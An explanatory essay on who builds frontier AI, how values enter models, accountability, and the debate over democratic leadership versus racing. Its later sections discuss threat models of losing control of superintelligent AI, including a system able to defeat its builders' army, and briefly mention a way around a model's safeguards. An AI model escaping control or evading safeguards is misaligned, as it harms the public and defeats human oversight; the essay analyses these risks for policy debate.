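# Concentration of Frontier AI Development: Accountability, Embedded Values and the Risks of Racing

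## Who builds frontier AI, and how values get into it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to produce answers, computer code and plans of action. People use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or through products that other businesses build on them. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains systems at or near this level of capability. There are few of them. Most are American companies, and nearly all the rest are Chinese. These developers decide much about how their models behave, including what counts as a fair account of a war, which requests to refuse and when to offer an opinion. Their decisions shape the ordinary answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

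The dispute over who should build frontier AI involves two conflicting concerns. It may matter a great deal whether the companies building it are based where the public can find out what they did and object to it. But if it matters who leads, every contender has a reason to hurry, and many researchers think hurrying is how a catastrophe would happen.

### Three kinds of concentration

People who say that AI development is too concentrated may mean concentration among companies, countries, or the suppliers of chips and computing power that both depend on. The figures for the three differ enough that they are best considered separately.

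The lead in frontier AI changes hands often among three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on the industry, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the top score for 352 days. Seventeen models took the top spot after it through June 2026, all of them from these three companies, and the median stay was about seven weeks. These figures slightly overstate the turnover, because Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

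Just below the record the field is wider. These are the best scores of nine developers in Epoch's data as of June 2026:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | No |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | No |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | No |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | No |
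| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | Yes |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | No |

The margins of error are wide (Alibaba's runs from about 151 to 160), and the ranking changes every seven weeks, so it is soon out of date. Still, the scores did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI and Anthropic scored well above every other company and accounted for most of the American lead that month. Google and Meta were closer to Alibaba than to OpenAI, and xAI, an American company, scored below four Chinese ones.

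The last column of the table distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, or "weights", so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's cloud partners. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was statistically no better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher. An earlier Epoch study found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Edwards and Emberson give two reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because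 their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

That gap overlaps heavily with the one between the United States and China, since nearly all the leading Chinese models have had open weights while frontier American models have stayed closed, as Epoch AI points out. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the table, is closed.

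Published estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from almost nothing to more than half a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. Business Today (2026) cites the report's figure, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. Epoch measures the gap in time, by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting back to the last day when the leading American model scored no better. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, this gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. The newest estimate is six and a half months, from *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk.

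Much of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. In the table above, GPT-5.5 Pro beats Qwen3.7-Max by 8 points, or about 5% of its score, though percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. The record has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap is also about seven months of progress. Someone choosing a chatbot can reasonably care about the 5%, but estimating how long the front runner could pause before a rival drew level requires the gap in months. The sources still conflict on who has led. According to Stanford's report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has ever topped Epoch's index. The tests are part of the problem, and Stanford HAI warns in the same chapter that doubts about their reliability are growing.

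The United States has far more compute than China, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on the same Epoch release, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China holds about 18% of the chips by number. China's chips are much weaker on average.

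These shares are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly sixteen to one, more than twice what Epoch AI's percentages imply, possibly because the larger figure counts chips that American companies own abroad. Epoch's published ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to get significantly closer to the American cloud giants.

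The AI industry is most concentrated among its suppliers. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia dominates chip design. Its Blackwell chips alone made up half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, according to Epoch estimates cited in a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

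Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as renting nearly all the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic therefore depends partly on Google, one of its two main rivals, for the machines it trains on. However, ownership measures potential more than use. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers yet; cloud customers, advertising systems and search use a great deal of it.

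Reducing one kind of concentration can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A fourth American company at the frontier would spread power among companies but give Brazil no more of it. A Chinese developer that caught up would end the American monopoly on record-setting models, but it might still train on chips from the same Taiwanese factories.

### How values get into a model

A model's embedded values are the judgements, priorities and refusals that result from its training data, its later training and its developer's rules. Following one disputed question, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", through these stages shows how values enter at each. The People's Republic of China claims the island as a province. An elected government in Taipei runs it, with its own army and currency. About a dozen states recognise that government, and the United States acknowledges Beijing's position without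 endorsing it. Even the wording can reflect a position, since a mainland newspaper writes of "the leader of the Taiwan region" where a British one writes of "Taiwan's president".

Training begins with the model learning to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text. At this stage it picks up the phrasings that are common in each context. If most English sources treat Taiwan as a country in all but formal status, the model will tend to continue English sentences that way, and it may continue Chinese sentences quite differently. The developer writes almost none of this text, but it chooses the mix of languages, the sites to exclude and the filters for quality. It also inherits other people's choices. Censors had already been over much of the mainland Chinese web before any developer copied it, so an American company that trains on those pages is training on censored text.

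Next comes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a manner. Typically the developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has people (or another model) compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and trains the model to produce the kind that wins. Some arithmetic shows how much power sits here. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, which sets out both governments' positions, and 30 prefer answer B, which says plainly that Taiwan is a country. The standard method fits a score r to each answer so that the gap between the scores reproduces the vote:

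r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Further training then multiplies the model's odds of giving A over B by e^(0.85/β), where β is a number the developer picks to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 4,800, so a model that began evenly split between the two answers will almost never give B. Real training is messier than this idealised version, but it has the same tendency, and a 70–30 split among raters can become near-unanimity in the product. The developer also chose the raters and wrote their instructions.

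Those instructions increasingly come from a written document, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Under both, the model is roughly meant to be even-handed on contested political questions and to use neutral language. The developer uses the document to guide raters, or has a model grade draft answers against it. Applying such a rule to Taiwan still requires someone to decide whether the island's status is contested and which wording is neutral, and Beijing and Taipei would answer both questions differently. Chinese developers must also follow state regulations, in force since 2023, that forbid generative AI services to produce content that undermines national unity.

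A guardrail is a rule or technical safeguard that determines which requests a model declines. It can be behavior the model learned in post-training, or a separate program that checks the question or the answer and intervenes. Reporters who tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 saw a separate program intervene. On some sensitive questions about China, the app wrote several sentences, then deleted them and suggested another subject. People who ran the published weights on their own machines did not encounter that filter, but they still got the answers DeepSeek had trained into the model.

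The operator's instructions come last. An operator is a business that builds a product on somebody else's model, and it usually begins each conversation with text the user never sees. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told dozens of foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a country. An airline that runs a booking assistant today could comply with such a demand by adding one sentence to the hidden text, whatever the model would otherwise have said. The developer's rules limit what operators may ask for, but ordinary choices of wording are well within those limits.

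All this makes responsibility hard to trace. A traveller who gets an evasive reply about Taiwan cannot tell from the reply whether the evasion came from the web, the raters, the rulebook, a filter or the airline. The layers also change at different speeds. Retraining a model takes weeks or months, while an operator or developer can rewrite a hidden instruction in an afternoon without changing the weights.

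### Accountability, scrutiny and contestation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI developer that publishes a long safety document has explained itself. If nobody has the standing to question it and impose consequences for a bad answer, Bovens would call this transparency rather than accountability.

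His definition leaves open who the forum is. Investors can question a developer's executives and replace them. A Chinese developer answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can ask how a model handles Taiwan, reject the answer and order the service offline. That relationship meets every part of the definition, but it does nothing for a citizen who thinks Taiwan is a country. So it matters to whom a developer is accountable. In most of the argument over frontier AI, people mean accountability to a body that acts for the public.

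Scrutiny is weaker, and means that outsiders can find out what a developer did and how its model behaves, whether or not they can do anything about it.

Contestation means that outsiders can challenge a developer's decision with some prospect of changing it. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind. He concluded that voting every few years is not enough to make a government's power acceptable, because people also need to be able to dispute particular decisions. To do that, they need reasons they can argue with, a channel for raising the complaint, and a forum that will hear it and could rule in their favor, though success is not guaranteed.

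He was writing about states, and the idea may not carry over to chatbots, because nobody has to use a particular one and a customer who dislikes its answers can leave. This objection is fair, but it is weaker when three companies hold all the records, or when a school or an employer picked the tool, than when there are many sellers to choose from.

People can scrutinise OpenAI's Model Spec quite well, but they have little power to contest it. Because OpenAI publishes the document, a teacher in Taipei can read its rules for political questions, put her own questions to ChatGPT, and publish every place where its behaviour departs from the rules. But she might think a rule itself is wrong, and that treating her country's existence as one view among several already concedes something to Beijing. OpenAI does not have to hear that objection, and she cannot appeal to an independent body. In 2025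 the company surveyed about a thousand people around the world on the document and changed some passages afterwards. But it chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, which puts it in the position of Pettit's kindly master, who may treat people well but still holds power over them.

If the model were open-weight, the teacher could also change her own copy. Perplexity, an American search company, did this in February 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on which the original had followed the Chinese government's line. This changed Perplexity's copy but not DeepSeek's decision, and it took money and engineers that a teacher does not have.

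### Five positions

Five answers recur in the debate over who should build frontier AI and on what terms. Some people hold more than one.

1. Democracies should stay ahead, because their courts, elections and press can correct a developer, and an authoritarian state that got there first might never have to give the advantage up.
2. Racing to lead is itself the danger, because each contender has a reason to skimp on safety in order to arrive first, and a system that nobody can control is a disaster under any flag.
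3. Concentration is dangerous wherever it sits, because a company or government with far better AI than everyone else could slip the checks that now restrain it, in a democracy too.
4. Countries with no frontier developer need capacity of their own or a real say over other people's, because otherwise their citizens live with values that foreigners chose and can withdraw or alter at will.
5. Every frontier developer should work under the same binding limits at the same time, because only then does caution cost nobody their place.

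## The case that democracies should lead

Anthropic has published the fullest recent version of the case for democratic leadership. Its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened its limits on China's access to chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has let those limits weaken, Chinese developers are at most a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has a large say in the rules for AI. Much of the reasoning comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) then proposed a coalition of democracies to act on this reasoning.

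Anthropic would profit from much of what it asks for. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and a law against copying its models' outputs would protect its main product. Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that the compulsory safety testing Amodei wants would cost Anthropic little, since it already runs such tests, but would burden smaller rivals. However, Anthropic also loses customers by refusing to serve any company in which Chinese owners hold a majority, wherever that company operates. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, described this policy to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Opponents of the controls also have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying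 for permission to sell to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

People with no company to promote have reached similar conclusions. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and the first sweeping export controls followed three weeks later. Sullivan had a different interest, since he spoke for a government that wanted American primacy. The two groups are also no longer fully separate, because Chhabra worked on technology policy in the same White House before he joined Anthropic.

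The Trump administration agrees about who should be ahead, but for different reasons. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The White House also wants leading open-weight models "founded on American values", and wants Chinese models checked for Communist Party talking points. According to Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025), the plan lets industry move as fast as it wants in the name of competition. Anthropic dislikes the word "race", since there is no finish line at which one side wins, and it wants a lead partly so that developers can slow down. A government could use the same lead to speed up development or to slow it down.

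### The argument about power

Anthropic's argument about power has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The political system of the country that builds the strongest AI shapes the rules and norms for AI everywhere.
2. Elected governments answer to their citizens. The CCP does not.
3. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could do the work without them.
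4. So the strongest AI should come from democracies.

The claim about norms depends on two mechanisms, early access and adoption. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and chain them together into an attack. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it on American infrastructure before anyone had a defence. Adoption matters because if banks, hospitals and ministries around the world run on one country's models and data centres, that country gains influence over the terms on which they use AI.

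Amodei thinks both would compound, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a modest lead could grow into a very large one. By June he was comparing a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts most of this. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI, he argues that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. China has large cloud providers, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so a Chinese model that matched the best American one would not put China ahead in using it. Ding also distrusts predictions about how people will live based on where their technology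 comes from. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. He sees no better reason to expect Chinese AI to spread dictatorship to countries whose governments have not already chosen it.

But AI may not spread like electricity. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to use electric motors well, whereas a government with a better hacking model can start using it the same week. Ding grants that the hacking example has some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a developer to tell the state first, though he finds the rules vague. On AI that improves itself, he cites a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes. This is weak evidence about what much stronger systems would do. The argument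 from early access therefore holds up fairly well against the history he cites, at least for cyberattacks. The argument from adoption is weaker, because it holds only if users adopt a supplier's politics along with its software.

The premise about enforcers is the most original part of the case. A dictator who wants to watch everyone must hire watchers, and one who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it. Amodei lists four kinds of AI that could weaken this limit:

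- swarms of armed drones that obey any order
- surveillance that reads all of a country's communications and lists the disloyal
- propaganda that works on one person for years
- a strategic adviser better than any human one

Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

But a democratic lead would not obviously stop any of this inside China. A model can be good enough for surveillance there without being the world's best, and Amodei concedes that an AI-enabled dictatorship may be the default outcome in the country. He replies that democracies with a commanding lead could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and that fewer chips would leave the CCP with less computing power for repression. He says little about how containment would restrain the police in Xinjiang. The premise gives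 a better reason to stop a dictatorship from gaining power over other countries than to expect relief for the people already living under one.

### Whether a developer answers to its democracy

American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, can vote out their government. However, American frontier developers are private companies, and a company in a democracy answers to the public only as far as the law, or the threat of a law, requires.

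By Amodei's own account, American regulation of AI developers does not go very far. In June he described Anthropic's support for transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He then asked for much more. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would have no reason to propose such rules if American developers already worked under them. In January he had complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even milder ideas. The Action Plan did not call for any new federal AI regulation, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free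 Speech*.

A defender can reply that even when neither is acting, Congress can still pass a law and a court can still hear a case, and the prospect of either may improve behaviour beforehand. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, in early 2025 that when one company is visibly more careful than the rest, regulators have more reason to act against the careless ones.

A developer in a democracy can face consequences for its conduct. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's account, the concern was a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, though it publicly called the flaw narrow and said other companies' models had the same capability. But the order came from the executive branch and concerned security, and it gave ordinary users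 no way to challenge how Claude handles a disputed question.

When AI is built in a democracy, citizens have the means to hold its developer accountable, which is much better than having no such means. But this alone doesn't show that democracies should lead, because that conclusion depends on who will actually shape the technology in the next few years, and Americans have so far left most of that to the companies.

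### What citizens of other countries would gain

The weakness is greater for people outside the United States. A user in Nairobi cannot vote out the American president, but the June order covered foreign nationals like her, as well as those living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Fudan University, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not easily separate its users by nationality. Citizens of other democracies lost access because of a decision they had no say in.

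She might also pay more in Anthropic's preferred future, where Chinese companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic fears a future in which Chinese developers sell cheap, adequate models across poorer countries. It treats those sales as a source of CCP influence, which they may well be, but they would also give buyers a choice of supplier and lower bills.

Amodei's answer is the coalition, whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, agree on safety standards, speed up one another's approval of new medicines and defend each other against hostile AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Established democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they met the standards, each keeping authority over its own affairs. Some benefits don't require membership. People around the world use Firefox, and Anthropic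 reports that the browser's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

These are substantial gains, and someone living near an aggressive autocracy might value the defence most. But nearly all of them are forms of protection or access, and the coalition's founders would set the terms. The June essay also puts Americans' safety first. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States, on the grounds that nothing justifies using them on Americans, but allow them abroad for defence against an invasion such as Russia's of Ukraine. Yao and Guo object that a rule meant to protect humanity would not stop at the American border. The exception for Ukraine is defensible, but the essay contains no comparable guarantee for foreigners against these weapons.

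### A lead as time to be careful

Anthropic also makes a safety argument for a large American lead, which does not depend on the arguments above. If Chinese and American developers are level, each has a reason to release its next model before it has finished testing, and each government has a reason to delay rules that might slow its own developers. Anthropic argues that a large lead would reduce this pressure. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, citing American government tests of DeepSeek and a count in which only 3 of the top 13 Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation.

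Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that if America is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time on making its systems safe and remain in front. If China carried on at its usual speed, American developers would still be 18 months ahead. Spending the same six months on safety would reduce a 12-month lead to six months, and the present lead of about seven months to about one, which is less than the disagreement between published estimates of the gap. On Epoch AI's index, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be about 14 to 28 points, compared with the 8 points that separated the two countries' best models in June.

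The subtraction treats the United States as a single competitor, but it has at least three companies in the race. They overtake one another every few weeks, so a company that paused alone for six months would fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework to bind all the companies in democracies at once. He thinks that is possible at home, because every company there must obey the same law, but nearly impossible between the United States and China, because nobody can enforce a law on both.

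This relies heavily on a law that American politicians have shown little desire to pass. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation make an "absolutely correct" argument when they say China would jump ahead if America slowed down. In his view, America has to secure a lead first, and the objection would then no longer hold. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake might see a 12-month lead as a reason to seek a 24-month one. Nothing in the safety argument ensures that anyone would use the extra time for safety work, and whether developers have done so in the past is an empirical question. Ding also doubts the premise that a large lead is safer than a small one, and cites a formal model of racing with mixed results.

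Anthropic expects the lead to help with diplomacy as well, because it thinks Beijing would have more reason to bargain with a country it could not quickly catch. Amodei's hopes for such talks are modest. He told ChinaTalk that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer, which he thought worth having. In January he named biological weapons as one narrow area where real restraint might be possible, since dictatorships do not want bioterrorism either.

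### Chips, copying and China's response

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can widen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Only the first leaves less time for caution. Chip controls are central to his case because they seem to offer both safety and leadership, while most policies trade one for the other.

Anthropic thinks the existing controls work but can be evaded. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. A third way around the controls is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, at a fraction of the original cost. In February 2026 Anthropic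 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party. Ding thinks a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated half a million books is badly placed to complain about copying, and he cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI development too. The book settlement has no bearing on whether distillation narrows the gap. If it does, preventing distillation would lengthen the lead, regardless of who complained.

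American policy has been inconsistent. The controls began in October 2022 and tightened a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirements worldwide, and in May the Trump administration declined to enforce the extension. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip one step below the best. By the end of May 2026 his administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

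US policy changed direction again in November 2026, as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a new rule on the overseas data centres that Anthropic had complained about. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

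Ding argues that such controls would harden the rivalry they are meant to manage. He says they push China to build chips and supply chains that no foreign government can cut off, and make cooperation on safety less likely. That harm could be especially serious if a future agreement relied on devices inside the chips to verify that both sides were keeping it. Anthropic answers that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have still not closed the gap. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, will halve to 2% in 2027. Amodei thinks China will build its own chips whatever America does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime.

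After Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports to steer its companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping more. Amodei would predict this, since China turned down chips that America was willing to sell. But Beijing made that choice after three years of restrictions had shown it the risks of dependence, so the controls may have helped to create the determination he describes, and the episode does not show which explanation is right.

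The disagreement is mostly about when AI will transform military and economic power. Amodei admits that controls can delay China by a few years at most, after which it will make the chips it needs. If the transformation comes around 2028, the delay will still be in effect. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks plausible, the delay will have ended by then, and China will have an independent chip industry and less reason to cooperate. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected the decisive systems in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's date is now 2028. Amodei says he would refuse to sell chips even on a much longer timeline. That may be right, but he could then no longer promise that America would be ahead when the decisive systems arrived.

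### When a democracy is the danger

The argument about enforcers applies to any government that commands powerful AI. In January Amodei ranked the actors he feared most. Democracies with strong AI came second, after the CCP, and AI companies were also on the list. He wrote that democracies rely on officers and officials to refuse unlawful orders, but that a government might bypass these people because AI tools need so few operators. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it. He also observed that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies.

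Amodei therefore argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Existing law does not reliably prevent either. The American government could probably record every conversation held on public streets without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties. In June he also proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, that agencies should no longer be allowed to buy personal data in bulk to analyse it, and that anyone facing adverse government action should have a right to AI as good as the government's.

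Anthropic's own business shows how hard Amodei's limits may be to maintain. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that the company has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplies Claude to classified networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The article says these deals do not fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but warns that products he sells to defend democracy abroad could strengthen autocracy at home.

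Amodei replies that if democracies held back, the most capable AI would belong to governments with even fewer restraints, and that a balance between several AI powers would still leave each dictatorship free to repress its own people. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants democracies to stand aside, but it is less reassuring about a democracy that is 12 to 24 months ahead of everyone and has begun to ignore its courts, because no other country would have comparable AI with which to resist it. Given his concession, the case for democratic leadership holds only if the leading country remains a democracy for as long as it leads, which his proposed limits are meant to ensure. Those limits were still proposals when he published them in June. In the same essay, he expected powerful AI within a year or two if the trend held and noted that Congress can take several years to act.

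## The case that racing to lead raises the risk

Many critics of the case for democratic leadership agree that it would be bad for the CCP to control the world's strongest AI. But they argue that racing to get there first is itself a main source of danger. They fear the race will end in a war between the contenders, or in an AI system that its own developer cannot control. Their objection can hold even if both outcomes are unlikely, as long as racing makes them considerably more likely.

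### Talk of a race

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of racing can do harm even before anyone starts racing. A government that keeps hearing it is in a race feels less secure, treats a rival's ordinary research as a threat and finds it harder to cooperate on safety. If it speeds up, the rival has a real reason to speed up too. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was well ahead, but the supposed gap helped to justify a large American build-up, which the Soviets then tried to match.

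Ó hÉigeartaigh's later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), disputes that China is racing the United States to superintelligence at all. Beijing's decision to leave hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong supports him a little, since a government that expected the decisive systems by 2028 would probably have let the chips in. The decision is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, whose ambitions may differ from their government's.

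The complaint about rhetoric doesn't hold if another country really is close to building something dangerous. People should then say so, even if it raises tensions. Anthropic avoids the word "race", but a policy paper calling for the US government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months may sound much the same to Chinese officials. The larger dispute is about how dangerous the contest would be.

### If the winner could defeat everyone else

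Advocates of racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing extremely dangerous.

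ASI would give one state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it removed the threat of nuclear retaliation. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this risk. The first is that its rivals don't understand what ASI would do, but then they would not be racing. The second is secrecy, which the project's need for electricity, hardware and staff would make impossible. The third is that the rivals think they have a good chance of winning themselves, in which case the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

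A rival that is 12 to 24 months behind, and believes the leader is about to become invincible, has more reason to attack than one that is nearly level. This complicates the argument that a long lead gives the leader time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

These premises also make losing control of ASI more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the resulting system. Losing control would also have worse consequences, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall.

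Their argument is strongest against people who firmly hold both premises, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The argument is weaker against someone who, like Ding, expects AI to spread slowly through the economy. Katzke and Futerman also accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to build ASI. It is less clear how well the argument applies to Amodei, because he expects a modest lead to grow very large but also wants to use part of it for safety.

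A common reply is that racing may be terrible but is unavoidable, because if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* takes issue with this reply, which treats the race as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but neither can do anything about it alone. Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, which has different payoffs. These are their illustrative numbers, with the American payoff first:

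| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

The payoffs also determine how much Washington must trust China for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose Washington thinks China will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. But if mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, p has to be above one half. If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

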